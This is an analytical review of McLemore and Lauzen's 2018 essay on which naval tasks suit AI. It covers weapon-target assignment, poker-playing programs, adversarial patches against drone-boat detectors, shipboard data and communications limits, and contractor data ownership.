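# Connor McLemore and Hans Lauzen's essay "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence in Naval Warfare"

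## The essay, its authors and its main claim

In *The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence in Naval Warfare* (2018), two US Navy officers, Connor McLemore and Hans Lauzen, argued that the Navy's discussion of artificial intelligence (AI) had to move from "we need it" to "this is how we get it," and that the Navy should decide which tasks to give AI. They expected AI to do some naval jobs better than people and to remain worse at others, and they thought that the officials who decide what the Navy buys lacked the few concepts that would help them tell these jobs apart.

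McLemore and Lauzen adapted a remark by the statistician George Box, writing that "essentially all AI is wrong, but some is useful". They called a system useful if it produced good enough results at least a little faster, better or cheaper than people did. A system can pass that test for one task and fail it for another, so they wanted the Navy to argue about specific tasks rather than AI in general.

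The essay appeared on 12 June 2018 in War on the Rocks, a website for analysis and debate on foreign policy and national security. Ryan Evans had introduced the site in *Introducing War on the Rocks* (2013). The University of Texas at Austin, on its *War on the Rocks* page, describes the site's writers as scholars of war and people who have served or worked in war zones. Its readers seem to be similar. InfluenceWatch, a site that profiles organisations, reports that Evans wanted paying members to mix with servicemembers, think-tank staff, civil servants and congressional aides, and that there were roughly 900 paying members in 2017. They are only part of the site's audience, and nobody has published a count of who read this essay. But the outlet suited McLemore and Lauzen, who were writing for people with some say over naval spending and not for engineers.

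### The authors and their office

Both men worked in N81, the Assessment Division on the staff of the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer. N81 advises on what is worth buying but does not build or buy anything itself. Gustafson (2021), in *Reserve Operations Analysts Bring the Science to Navy Decision Making*, calls it the central hub of the Navy's analysts and gives its mission as analysis to support Navy decisions, including those about requirements and future spending. In 2021 its reservists were supporting studies on subjects ranging from the make-up of the future fleet to the causes of late ship maintenance. The U.S. Navy's *OPNAVINST 3050.25* (2012), a standing instruction, also required N81 to judge programmes as wholes, counting crews, training, maintenance and spare parts as well as the weapon's capability.

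McLemore and Lauzen apply that way of thinking throughout the essay. They treat an AI system as a purchase with parts and running costs, and ask what each part adds and what it will cost. According to a note at the end of the essay, the views are theirs alone, not the division's findings.

McLemore, then a lieutenant commander with 18 years of service, was an operations analyst and a naval flight officer on the E-2C, a radar aircraft that flies from carriers. He had graduated from the Navy's Topgun school and had two master's degrees, one of them from the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California. He had returned there in 2014 as a military assistant professor and the officer in charge of its operations research programme. Lauzen, a lieutenant, had begun as a surface warfare officer and then become an Information Professional officer, in the branch that runs the Navy's networks and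 communications. According to the NPS Foundation's *Lt. Cmdr. Hans Lauzen, USN*, he had served on a destroyer and then run the combat information centre of an amphibious assault ship. At N81 he used scientific studies and wargame results to guide investment in communications. The essay's two most distinctive emphases are planning problems and how little data a ship at sea can send or receive. These match the two careers closely, though neither author has said who wrote which part.

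Lauzen moved to the White House Military Office in 2019 and later returned to study at the Naval Postgraduate School, where he worked on keeping unmanned vessels and aircraft in contact with distant commanders when an enemy interferes with the links. McLemore left the Navy and became a principal operations research analyst at the consultancy CANA. He kept writing about AI and about military decisions more broadly. In *Military Readiness Modeling*, a conference talk, he proposed that the Pentagon estimate the probability that a unit will be ready for a given mission at a given time, instead of asking whether the unit is ready. According to *CEU Course*, a 2026 course notice from the nonprofit ProbabilityManagement.org, he has since co-written an article on assigning weapons to targets. Planners usually choose the assignment that does the most damage on average. The article proposes choosing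 the one that gives the best chance of winning the engagement, which can be a different assignment because a few lopsided victories can raise a plan's average.

### What the authors mean by AI

McLemore and Lauzen use the word "AI" for several different things, and a reader needs five terms to follow them.

Narrow AI is built or trained for one specified kind of task. A program that can only plan the day's flights for a group of amphibious ships is an example. Artificial general intelligence, which McLemore and Lauzen also call "thinking AI", could work through unfamiliar problems across many fields. At sea, it could work out a response to an enemy tactic nobody had described to it, as a good officer might. McLemore and Lauzen wrote in 2018 that it "exists only in science fiction", and all their recommendations concern narrow systems.

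That two-way division was clearer in 2018 than it is now. *Overview* (2026), a budget guide from the Department of War, formerly the Defense Department, describes GenAI.mil, a service that gives the whole department access to the newest American commercial models. A single such model can draft text, write code and answer questions on many subjects, so "narrow" describes it poorly. McLemore and Lauzen's advice depends less on the label than it may seem, because the tasks they want to automate are narrow, whatever else the software might do.

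Machine learning means producing a program by fitting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. To make a program that spots warships, people first sort thousands of pictures of warships into categories, and a learning algorithm then adjusts the program until its answers match theirs. The finished program performs automated pattern recognition, which means it searches large amounts of data, such as hours of surveillance video, for the pattern it has learned.

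The last term, operations research, does not appear in the body of the essay, but it describes much of the essay's content. It is the use of mathematics to find good plans under stated limits. The Navy often calls it operations analysis, and it is much older than the current interest in AI. Gustafson traces it to British scientists who studied the early-warning radar network around the time of the Second World War, found limitations that nobody had noticed and devised ways round them. Later groups helped to improve the tactics used against submarines. One of the essay's naval examples is scheduling the supply ships that refuel and restock warships at sea. A single supply ship can visit ten warships in 3,628,800 different orders. A planner gives the computer the ships' positions, speeds and fuel states, adds the rule that no warship may run low, and has it search for the quickest order that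 obeys the rule. This search needs no examples of past schedules and involves no learning in the ordinary sense.

The essay calls two kinds of software artificial intelligence: software that learns from examples what something looks like, and software that calculates a plan from rules and quantities that people have written down. McLemore and Lauzen name five tasks as candidates for automation: scheduling replenishment at sea, routing aircraft for amphibious groups, allocating radio frequencies, pairing a ship's weapons with the threats in a swarm (many drones, boats or missiles attacking together), and coordinating the Navy's own swarms against moving targets. All five are essentially planning problems. Their main example of machine learning is recognising warships in images, which they use mostly to show what can go wrong.

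The two kinds of program fail in different ways, which matters for judging the argument. A recognition program goes wrong when a ship no longer looks like the ships in its training pictures, and it may give no sign of the error. A planning program goes wrong when its inputs are out of date or the people who set it up left out an important limit. Success or failure in image recognition is therefore weak evidence of whether a computer can plan a ship's defence. In practice the two are often used together, since a program that pairs weapons with threats depends on another system to identify the threats.

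### The $62.5 million

McLemore and Lauzen opened the essay by writing that the Navy was requesting $62.5 million "for AI and rapid prototyping" in the budget for fiscal 2019, which began in October 2018. They gave no breakdown and named no source.

A likely source for the essay's $62.5 million total is a February 2018 report in C4ISRNET, which covers military technology. It identified two Navy items in the same budget request that mentioned AI: $13.5 million for training, including games to teach warfighting and decision-making, and $49 million for a programme called Rapid Prototype Development. The two add up to exactly $62.5 million, and the name of the second fits McLemore and Lauzen's wording. The match is still an inference, since they do not say how they reached their total.

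If the inference is right, the $62.5 million is a rough measure of what the Navy meant to spend on AI. The prototyping programme also covered directed-energy and hypersonic weapons, and the budget summary did not give AI's share of the $49 million. Even the training item included money for collecting terrain data. The total may also leave out some AI work, because C4ISRNET mentioned that the Navy wanted AI techniques for its submarine combat systems but gave no separate price for them.

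A year later, in *Finding Artificial Intelligence Money in the Fiscal 2020 Budget*, Cornillie searched the Pentagon's research and development request for five terms: artificial intelligence, machine learning, deep learning, neural network and predictive analytics. The Navy led the services, with 60 activities worth $886 million, about fourteen times the figure in the essay. The difference does not show fourteenfold growth in one year, because Cornillie used a different method, which counted the full value of any activity with one of the terms anywhere in its title or description.

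Cornillie acknowledged how much the total depends on the search terms. Adding "autonomy" and "autonomous" raised it for the whole Pentagon from $4 billion to more than $7.9 billion. Of the 254 AI activities carried over from fiscal 2019, more than 70 had shown no recognisable AI component the year before. Some of those projects may have added machine learning to existing tools, while others may only have added AI terms to their descriptions at a time when such terms attracted funding.

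The fiscal 2027 request is no easier to read. Potter, Austin and Behning (2026), in *Department of the Navy Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, put the department's total, including the Marine Corps, at $377.5 billion. The Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026), which lists research spending line by line, shows $36.2 billion for the Navy. One line has AI in its title, "Undersea Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning". HigherGov's *Undersea Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning (AI/ML)* page describes this programme as a new effort to apply these techniques to undersea warfare. The Navy asked for $13.6 million for it, less than half the $29.3 million the programme had for fiscal 2026.

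That title alone is weak evidence that the Navy was losing interest in AI. At the U.S. Navy's budget briefing in April 2026, Rear Admiral Ben Reynolds spoke of AI tools for shipbuilding contracts and an AI-enabled network to keep forces supplied under fire. Money for such things can easily be listed under shipbuilding or logistics, where a search for AI in the titles would miss it.

The department-wide number has the opposite problem. The Department of War requested $58.5 billion. One chapter of its budget overview describes this as an investment in AI, and another describes it as an investment in both AI and joint command and control, the systems commanders use to direct forces from all the services. Of that sum, $46.0 billion is meant to fund computing infrastructure for several years. The overview sorts the main items by purpose, not by service, so it gives no Navy share to compare with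 the $62.5 million. A separate $54.0 billion goes to autonomous and remotely operated systems. It is unclear whether any of that counts as AI, and counting such systems nearly doubled Cornillie's total.

The money may also not arrive. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the Pentagon requested part of its AI funding as mandatory money. Congress approves discretionary money in yearly appropriations, but the mandatory part of this request, including the $46.0 billion for computing, depended on Congress passing a separate bill.

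The Pentagon clearly wants to spend far more on AI than it did in 2018, but these figures don't show how much more the Navy wants to spend. This barely weakens the essay, because McLemore and Lauzen used their number only to show that the Navy had begun to pay for AI, and two small requests are enough to show that. The problem with the totals even gives their complaint some support, because an organisation that cannot say which of its projects are AI has made little progress beyond saying that it needs AI.

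### Three questions

The rest of the essay covers which tasks suit AI, what a working system needs, and how far sailors should trust it. McLemore and Lauzen say the Navy should look for rules and patterns that are predictable and that an enemy would find hard to disrupt. They list data sources, communication paths and databases, algorithms, and interfaces as the parts a system needs. Once the system is connected to weapons, they expect too much trust to do more harm than too little.

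## Which naval tasks the essay would automate

McLemore and Lauzen argue that the Navy should automate tasks whose rules are predictable and hard to disrupt, and keep people on the rest. They reason that algorithms can learn a narrow job faster than any sailor if someone can describe its rules in advance and the rules hold. Algorithms fail when the rules change unpredictably, because they find correlations in data without understanding them. An opponent can also fool pattern-recognition software by altering the pattern it relies on.

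In the essay, a program needs only a small advantage over people to count as "useful". A program that writes a ship's defence plan faster than the staff would qualify, even if its plan were no better than theirs.

Predictable rules and resistance to an enemy are separate tests, though the essay usually mentions them together. A task can easily pass one and fail the other. For example, Navy manuals may describe exactly how to defend a ship against missiles, but the enemy decides what the ship's radar detects.

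### The five tasks

The essay names tasks to automate in two places and gives different reasons in each. It presents scheduling replenishment at sea and routing aircraft for amphibious groups as examples of work with describable, predictable rules. Near the end, it lists three other tasks that the Navy "should start to automate" because universities already give away suitable algorithms, Navy doctrine sets out the rules, and the Navy already collects the data to do the work by hand. None of those reasons concerns how an enemy could interfere with the tasks.

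| Task | What the program decides | What an enemy can change |
|---|---|---|
| Replenishment at sea | Which supply ship meets which warship, and when | Can sink or delay ships, but the fleet knows its own positions and fuel |
| Aircraft routing | Which aircraft carries which people and cargo each day | Can close routes, usually in ways the planners will notice |
| Radio frequency allocation | Which radios and jammers use which frequencies | Can jam frequencies and switch between them at will |
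| Pairing weapons with a swarm | Which weapon to fire at which threat | Can send decoys and disguise real threats |
| Coordinating the Navy's own swarms | Which drones pursue which moving target | Can move, hide or imitate the targets |

McLemore and Lauzen wanted the Navy to start with the last three tasks, which the enemy influences most. They considered this urgent, writing that the Navy's manual system of command and control is so slow that a capable swarming adversary could overwhelm it. A program could produce plans about as good as the staff's, orders of magnitude faster, and revise them as conditions changed.

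McLemore and Lauzen gave no timings, but a drone boat attack illustrates their claim. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, a study of defences against explosive drone boats, notes that a boat moving at 40 knots covers five nautical miles in under eight minutes. If ten such boats arrive together and a team deals with them one at a time, it has about 45 seconds for each. Johnson, Green and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, divide the process of using a weapon, from first detection to checking the result, into 28 functions, and the team would have to repeat many of them for each boat within those 45 seconds.

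This is good evidence that manual coordination gets worse as the number of attackers grows, but weaker evidence for automating the pairing of weapons with threats. McLemore and Lauzen did not say which step is slowest, and if a crew spends most of its time working out whether a contact is hostile, instant pairing saves little. Johnson and colleagues recall the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew was under severe time pressure, but its fatal mistake was misidentifying the target, which a better choice of missile would not have prevented.

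### Assigning weapons to threats

Weapon-target assignment means deciding which weapon to fire at which threat so that the expected damage is as small as possible. In its usual form, the planner looks for the assignment that minimises

Σᵢ Vᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Here Vᵢ is the value of threat i, meaning the damage it will do if it gets through. The probability that weapon j destroys threat i is pᵢⱼ, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if weapon j fires at threat i and 0 otherwise. Each term (1 − pᵢⱼ) is the chance that a shot fails. Multiplying these terms gives the chance that the threat survives everything fired at it, provided that one shot's failure does not make another's more likely. Multiplying by Vᵢ turns that chance into expected damage, and the sum covers all threats.

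Suppose a ship has three interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of a kill, and faces two threats that would do 10 and 6 units of damage. The first interceptor goes to the larger threat, where it cuts the expected damage by 7. The second goes to the smaller threat, because it prevents 4.2 units there and would prevent only 2.1 as a second shot at the larger one. The third goes to the larger threat, where it prevents 2.1 units instead of 1.26. The expected damage is then 10 × 0.3² + 6 × 0.3 = 2.7, compared with 3.54 if the ship fired one interceptor at the larger threat and two at the smaller.

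McLemore and Lauzen, both operations analysts, thought a computer should assign weapons to threats. The task suits a computer because twenty different weapons can be assigned to ten threats in 10²⁰ possible ways, and the threats keep moving.

If the threat rated 10 is a decoy, the program still sends two interceptors at it, and the single shot at the real threat leaves an expected loss of 1.8. Firing all three at the real threat would have reduced that to 0.16. The program's arithmetic is correct, but the enemy has falsified one of the numbers it uses.

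A planner can allow for doubt by lowering the value of a suspicious threat. If the estimated chance that the big threat is a decoy is 50%, its value falls to 5, and the best plan is to fire one shot at it and two at the other. Ignoring it becomes the best plan only when that chance reaches about 95%, so even a fairly unconvincing decoy can draw a shot.

Weapon-target assignment meets the essay's test of stable rules but not its test of resistance to an enemy, an inconsistency McLemore and Lauzen did not discuss. This is not a reason to have people pair weapons with targets, since a human crew would be looking at the same false contact with less time to think. But it does show that a fast pairing program increases reliance on whatever system identifies the threats.

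### What the poker result supports

The essay uses poker as its main evidence that software can cope with hidden information. McLemore and Lauzen wrote that in 2017 AI first beat professionals consistently in one-on-one play. Their description fits Libratus, a program that played 120,000 hands against four professionals over 20 days and finished about $1.77 million in chips ahead.

Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, explain how their program Libratus played one-on-one no-limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many to solve directly. Libratus first solved a simplified version of the game to get a rough strategy for the full game, called a blueprint. During each hand, it calculated a finer strategy for the situation it had reached, including replies to bets missing from the blueprint. According to *Depth-Limited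 Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018), doing this from the start of a hand would have taken too much computing, so Libratus looked up its moves in a precomputed table for the first half of each hand. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) describes another component, which extended the blueprint to cover moves its opponents had actually made.

The poker program Libratus did not need human examples, as McLemore and Lauzen said. It mostly calculated, looking for a strategy that no opponent could exploit, whatever cards the opponent held. The essay describes it as recognising winning patterns in hands it had generated itself, which makes it sound like software for spotting ships.

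Brown and Sandholm illustrate the idea with a coin. Alice sees how the coin landed, but Bob does not. She can sell the coin, gaining 50 cents if it is heads and losing 50 cents if it is tails, or ask Bob to guess. She loses a dollar if he guesses right and wins a dollar if he guesses wrong. If Bob always guesses heads, Alice can average 75 cents by selling on heads and asking him to guess on tails. If he randomly guesses heads a quarter of the time, she cannot average more than zero, so knowing how the coin landed gives her no advantage, even though Bob still doesn't know.

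This bears on the decoy problem, since a bluff is also a false input. Poker's rules limit bluffs, since every hidden card comes from a known deck, so Libratus could deal with them. A navy could plan against decoys in much the same way if it knew roughly how many the enemy had and what they could imitate, but not against a kind of decoy it had never heard of. The poker result therefore supports automating the essay's planning tasks better than McLemore and Lauzen realised, as long as planners can list the enemy's tricks beforehand.

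### Games with unfamiliar rules

To show where AI would fail, McLemore and Lauzen imagined a poker competition in which players could invent new rules for every hand. They expected the best AI of the day to lose unless people helped it.

Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026), in *GENSTRAT*, came close to building that competition. Their software generates new two-player betting games that language models must play from a written rulebook. One game has an eight-card deck, lets players risk losing a chip to peek at each other's cards, and deducts three points for each king. The researchers could calculate perfect play for 27 of their 50 games. Five leading models broke even against it, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips a deal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose a move with the best average result in 99.1% of its decisions.

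That settles the case where the rules are new but written down. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents a harder test using game-like puzzles with no instructions. The player has to discover by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning. People could solve all of the puzzles, but in March 2026 the leading AI systems scored below 1%.

The gap closed within months. In July, OpenAI's best model had scored 7.78%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in September when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software around it preserved its earlier reasoning. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. By November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

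The essay's remarks on general intelligence have aged badly. McLemore and Lauzen wrote that IBM's Watson, a program that won the quiz show Jeopardy, could not do the unstructured learning needed for a college degree. That was fair to Watson, but they took it as a limit on AI in general. Working out an unexplained game by experiment is also unstructured learning, though far short of four years of coursework. If "thinking AI" means a system that can work through unfamiliar problems in many fields, it is no longer only science fiction.

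People still disagree about whether to call such systems artificial general intelligence. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, a sceptic's first reaction to the model, Marcus (2026) found it impressive but denied that success on these puzzles proved general intelligence. Marcus expected it to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks and thought the key question was how robust the new ability is.

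Neither test is much like a naval battle. Shadarevian and colleagues gave the models an opponent but told them the rules, and the ARC puzzles have hidden rules but no enemy trying to mislead the player. In one experiment, Shadarevian and colleagues had models play against fixed strategies and scored their replies from 0 for the worst possible to 1 for the best. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 1 when they were told the opponent's strategy. Without being told, they scored 0.81 and 0.71, though they saw only a single deal at a time and so had little chance to learn it. McLemore and Lauzen can no longer justify keeping people on unpredictable tasks by saying that new rules defeat AI, but their warning about deception has held up better.

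### Disguised vessels

The essay's example of deception is a vessel whose appearance changes in ways the software's trainers did not expect. Reifschneider tested something similar on pictures of drone boats, using three detectors that found unaltered boats 91–96% of the time. Reifschneider then digitally added patches, which are patterns computed to confuse a detector, to the boats' hulls. When the attacker knew the detector or a closely related one, the patches hid the boat in 18–29% of attempts. Against a detector of a different design, they hid it in 5–8%. In 420 attempts, no patch made the software label the boat as a harmless type. Each rate is based on fewer than 40 images, and nobody tried the patches on a real hull.

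The low figure for an unfamiliar detector may not stay low. *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to make patches carry over better from one detector to another, using overhead images of ships.

Radar can still detect a patched boat, and a radar contact with no matching camera detection can set off an alarm. Ordinary disguise is harder to catch because the camera identifies a fishing boat and the radar also detects an object. Houthi forces in the Red Sea have attacked with fishing boats and have put dummies aboard their craft. Reifschneider assumed that such a disguise would fool the camera, without measuring how often, and looked for evidence unaffected by paint and dummies.

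That evidence was motion, tested in simulated attacks based on recorded boat traffic. One check measured how quickly a supposed pleasure boat was closing on its target. It flagged 94–95% of direct approaches at 15–20 knots, while a check on speed alone flagged about 12%. An attacker can stay under the closing-speed limit by approaching at an angle, but then takes longer to arrive. Used together, the two checks also flagged 12.3% of innocent approaches by pleasure boats.

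McLemore and Lauzen advise using pattern recognition only where an adversary would find the pattern hard to manipulate. Recognizing an attacking boat by how it moves is a good example, because an attacker can easily change the boat's appearance but would lose time and surprise by changing its movement.

The Navy is now putting such software on five destroyers, under a production contract with Applied Intuition reported in October, according to Naval Today's *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech* (2026). The system uses cameras and infrared sensors to detect, track and classify vessels, and it alerts the bridge to any on a dangerous course. Using it to avoid collisions fits the essay's advice well, since merchant crews want other ships to see them. The system also displays its classifications in the combat information centre, and it fits the advice less well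 if officers use them to pick out an attacker. The company can update the software while ships are at sea, which would shorten the time a disguise keeps working after somebody notices it.

### Support work and strategy

Some naval work has stable rules and involves no enemy. Mercer (2026), in *Navy Lieutenant Recognized for Innovative AI Maintenance Tool 'LOOKOUT AI'*, describes a program that ranks a warship's outstanding repairs. Lieutenant Jonathan Shepherd built it in under six weeks with software the Navy already had. It uses a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to score each job against criteria written for that class of ship. The captain in charge of the analytics group said it was not fully developed but already beat the usual way of sorting repairs. That would be enough to make it useful, but Mercer gives no measurements to support the claim. Shepherd, who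 has a master's degree in operations research, was due to transfer to N81, McLemore and Lauzen's old office.

Christian Heller, a Marine Corps intelligence officer, thought the Navy should begin with work of this kind. In *The Future Navy*, Heller (2019) proposed nine areas, including administration, logistics, training and intelligence. Businesses were already using AI for similar jobs, and systems unconnected to weapons avoid the ethical and policy questions that lethal ones raise. Heller agreed with McLemore and Lauzen about logistics but not about combat. He thought AI weapons were still years from regular use, while they wanted to start automating a ship's defence.

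Heller's rule is easier to apply, and mistakes in an office usually do less harm than mistakes in a battle. But an adversary can still interfere with work far from weapons, for example by planting false information in the social media posts that guide disaster response or in the material used for intelligence, both of which are on Heller's list. Starting with support work also doesn't help a ship that cannot respond to a swarm in time.

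William Glenney, a research professor at the U.S. Naval War College, was more concerned with high-level decisions. According to the college's report of a conference where McLemore also spoke, Glenney said that nobody had yet put Alfred Thayer Mahan, the American naval strategist, "in a box". The rules of war are sometimes unclear, and success can be hard to define. Glenney argued that software that recognises photographs might help to win a battle but would not do enough to help a commander win the campaign.

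McLemore and Lauzen would have agreed, since they wanted people to keep any task whose rules nobody can describe. But Glenney's point also applies to the tasks they wanted to automate. Before a program can assign weapons, someone has to decide how much each threat counts, such as 10 for one and 6 for another. If one missile is heading for a destroyer and another for a tanker that the fleet will need next week, those values depend on how the commander means to fight the campaign. The models of 2026 can work out the goal of an unexplained game, but only because the game's designer set one, whereas commanders and governments have to choose the goal in a war.

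## What a naval AI system needs

McLemore and Lauzen list four requirements for a naval AI system: data sources, communication paths and databases, algorithms, and interfaces. They write that meeting all four does not guarantee a useful system, but ignoring any one makes a useless system much more likely. For example, a program that pairs a ship's weapons with incoming drones needs radar tracks, links and databases to deliver them, an algorithm to calculate the pairings, and a screen where an officer can read the answer before the drones arrive. They expected the algorithm to cost less than the other parts.

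### Data

People have to sort a recognition program's training pictures by hand and remove the errors, because the program will learn a wrong label as readily as a right one. McLemore and Lauzen call this labour the "dirty secret" of machine learning. They add that a trained program usually needs new examples only when the patterns change. In a war, the patterns could change often. Stuart Wagner, then the Department of the Navy's chief data and AI officer, said in Breaking Defense's *New Navy-Marine AI and data strategy coming this fall* (2025) that each side in Ukraine was countering the other's innovations in under 24 hours.

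The Navy also has trouble reaching data it already holds, often in old databases that few other systems can read. McLemore and Lauzen thought moving everything into one shared store might be the long-term answer, but opening up the old databases would probably help sooner. The Navy is trying both. It plans to finish modernising its systems by late 2027, according to DVIDS's *Data*. NAVWAR, the command that buys the Navy's networks, describes in its *2025 Year in Review* an AI tool that answers questions using documents held in more than 100 Navy systems.

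Some data never reaches a database. Wagner told an audience in 2025 that much of what ships and aircraft record stays on board unexamined, and that combat aircraft often record over one flight's data on the next. "We were treating it like trash," he said. Engineers ashore had a similar problem with destroyers' machinery data until a Navy team built a tool to extract it. The engineers can now replay what the operators saw before and during a breakdown, according to NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships. Verity News' *Navy program turns ships into continuous data pipelines for AI development* (2026) describes a kit that the Navy received in early 2026 from Applied Intuition, the company supplying its vessel-detection software. The kit continuously gathers a ship's operating data for training AI.

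McLemore and Lauzen wanted the Navy to decide what information a system must produce, work out which data that requires, and estimate the cost of that data before settling the design. Small additions to what the system must produce can be expensive. A detector that only has to separate warships from other vessels needs pictures in a few broad categories, but if it also has to name each ship's class, someone must find and label pictures of every class. Lewis and Vavrichek (2019) likewise proposed starting with a naval problem and then asking whether AI suited it, in *An AI Framework for the Department of the Navy*.

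This advice works less well for learning about an enemy, because nobody can know in advance which recordings will reveal a new tactic. The sensible compromise is to keep recordings on board, where storage is fairly cheap, and be selective about what to transmit and label.

### The Air Operations Center contract

To show how expensive data can be, McLemore and Lauzen cited the Air Force's Air Operations Center 10.2, an upgrade to the system that commanders use to plan and direct air campaigns. They wrote that its cost had risen from $374 million to $745 million before the Air Force cancelled the contract. Defense News' *Air Force cancels Air Operations Center 10.2 contract, starts new Pathfinder effort* (2017) gives the same figures as estimates of development cost. The programme was also more than three years late. Senator John McCain complained that the Air Force had spent over half a billion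 dollars in ten years without getting any meaningful capability.

But the price of data does not seem to have caused the trouble. The upgrade focused on cybersecurity and an open design, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, reported that the Air Force stopped a round of tests halfway in 2016 because the software had so many serious functional and security faults. By then the government had twice formally warned the contractor, Northrop Grumman, about poor performance. A year later, DOT&E reported that the programme had missed its required milestones for a second time and that the Senate Armed Services Committee had refused further funding.

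The contract therefore shows how much it costs to make a large software system work and to prove that it does, which the essay barely mentions. It is a poor example of expensive data. The Air Force has since deployed parts of a successor, but DOT&E's *Air Operations Center* entry for fiscal 2024 notes that the successor still had no approved test strategy.

### Communications

McLemore and Lauzen expected ships to keep relying on radios and data links that were slow, expensive and poorly connected to one another, and that an enemy would try to disrupt. A link that carries 64 kilobits a second would take about 35 hours to send a gigabyte of imagery. It would take a fortieth of a second to send a 200-byte contact report, which is enough for a vessel's type, position, course and speed.

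This is a strong reason to run the recognition program on the ship and transmit only its findings. But a commander ashore then receives the label "fishing boat" without the picture, and cannot tell if the label is wrong. The pictures are still useful for retraining the program, but they may have to be sent another way. Wagner said it was often faster to fly a hard drive back to the United States than to transmit its contents.

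Satellite internet has changed this considerably. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite network, provides 30 to 50 megabits a second aboard Navy ships, according to Army Recognition, so the gigabyte takes about three to four and a half minutes. The Navy has put Starlink terminals on more than 60 ships, according to Reim in *U.S. Navy Seeks Antennas To Connect To 15 Sat Constellations At Once*. Crews use the new links for security updates and large files, DefenseScoop reports. The carrier USS Abraham Lincoln tested them for the data that F-35 fighters exchange with commands ashore, according to TWZ's *How life aboard a Navy aircraft carrier changed when high-speed internet arrived*. On an ordinary day, a ship with these terminals is no longer confined to the "relatively tiny streams" of data that McLemore and Lauzen described.

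A naval AI system may lose its satellite link in a war. An enemy can jam the signal or attack the satellites and ground stations, and the network can also fail on its own. In August 2025 a worldwide Starlink outage left two dozen uncrewed Navy boats adrift off California for almost an hour, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Marine Link, *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026). In tests that April, the network had struggled to control several vehicles at once. The owner can also cut the service. Reuters had earlier reported that Elon Musk switched off Starlink for Ukrainian troops who were trying to retake territory.

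In *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, written for the Center for International Maritime Security in July 2026, John Babick's minimum requirement is that AI run on the ship's own computers with no outside connection. (An XO, or executive officer, is a ship's second-in-command.) Babick notes that a transmission can show an enemy where a ship is, so a captain may have to give up a working link. The Navy is looking for an antenna that can use up to 15 satellite networks, which would help if one of them failed but not if the ship had to stay silent. The uses Babick suggests are suited to working offline, since a ship already holds its maintenance records, its logs and its instructions for fighting floods and fires.

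An uncrewed vessel needs onboard computing even more, because nobody is there to take over when the link drops. In October 2026 the Theodore Roosevelt carrier strike group became the first to sail with a medium-sized uncrewed vessel. According to Vincent (2026), in *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*, the acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, invited listeners to "imagine having more guns out there", but the Navy would not name the model. It has also not disclosed what the vessel carries. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raises the question of what happens to such a vessel if the enemy sinks the ship controlling it. If the vessel stops, the enemy can disable it by sinking the ship that controls it. If it carries on, the Navy has to decide beforehand what the vessel may do on its own.

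### Algorithms

McLemore and Lauzen advised the Navy to customise existing algorithms and to commission new ones only for a few problems. They pointed out that popular machine-learning software such as TensorFlow was free, and that published methods like those UPS uses to route its trucks could assign weapons to threats after "minor modifications".

McLemore and Lauzen are right that the mathematics is freely available, but their comparison with UPS routing makes the job sound easier than it is. A simple routing program adds up distances, whereas the value of a shot depends on what else the ship fires at the same threat. Researchers have published methods for that problem too, but the Navy still has to connect a method to a particular ship's radar and launchers and test the result against decoys, faulty tracks and missiles that arrive together.

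That work can cost far more than the algorithm. In a 2015 test of the older Air Operations Center system, upgrading one outside program meant updating two others to keep them compatible, and DOT&E found three serious faults in the result. Navy software also needs security approval before it can run on military networks, which can take months, according to Breaking Defense. A free algorithm needs the same approval. Wagner proposed trying new tools first on isolated networks, where a fault or hidden malware could not spread.

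The gains can still justify the expense. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that a Navy program cut one submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes. That is nearly a thousand times faster, in line with the essay's prediction that software would plan "orders of magnitude" faster than staff. The article does not give the quality of the plans or the cost of the program.

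The essay's advice fits planning software better than it fits the large language models the Pentagon now uses. The companies that own those models decide whether to sell access and on what terms.

### Ownership and oversight

McLemore and Lauzen wanted the Navy, rather than its contractors, to own its data and any analysis made from it, so that it could change contractors without losing either. Their example was Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to recognise objects in video from surveillance drones. Thousands of Google employees had signed a letter protesting the company's work on the project, and shortly before the essay appeared, Google announced that it would not renew its contract. McLemore and Lauzen predicted that other companies could take over the work because the Defense Department owned the data.

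Maven survived, and in August 2019 Lewis and Vavrichek listed it among the main projects of the Pentagon's new Joint AI Center. Owning the data probably helped, since a new company could train its software on the same labelled video.

Legally owning the data may not be enough if a contractor runs the system that collects and stores it. Taddeo, Kot and Burling Nebe (2026) argue that AI has put private technology companies at the forefront of collecting, managing and analysing defence data. If only one company's tools can read a ship's recordings, the Navy could find it hard to switch to another contractor even if it owns every file.

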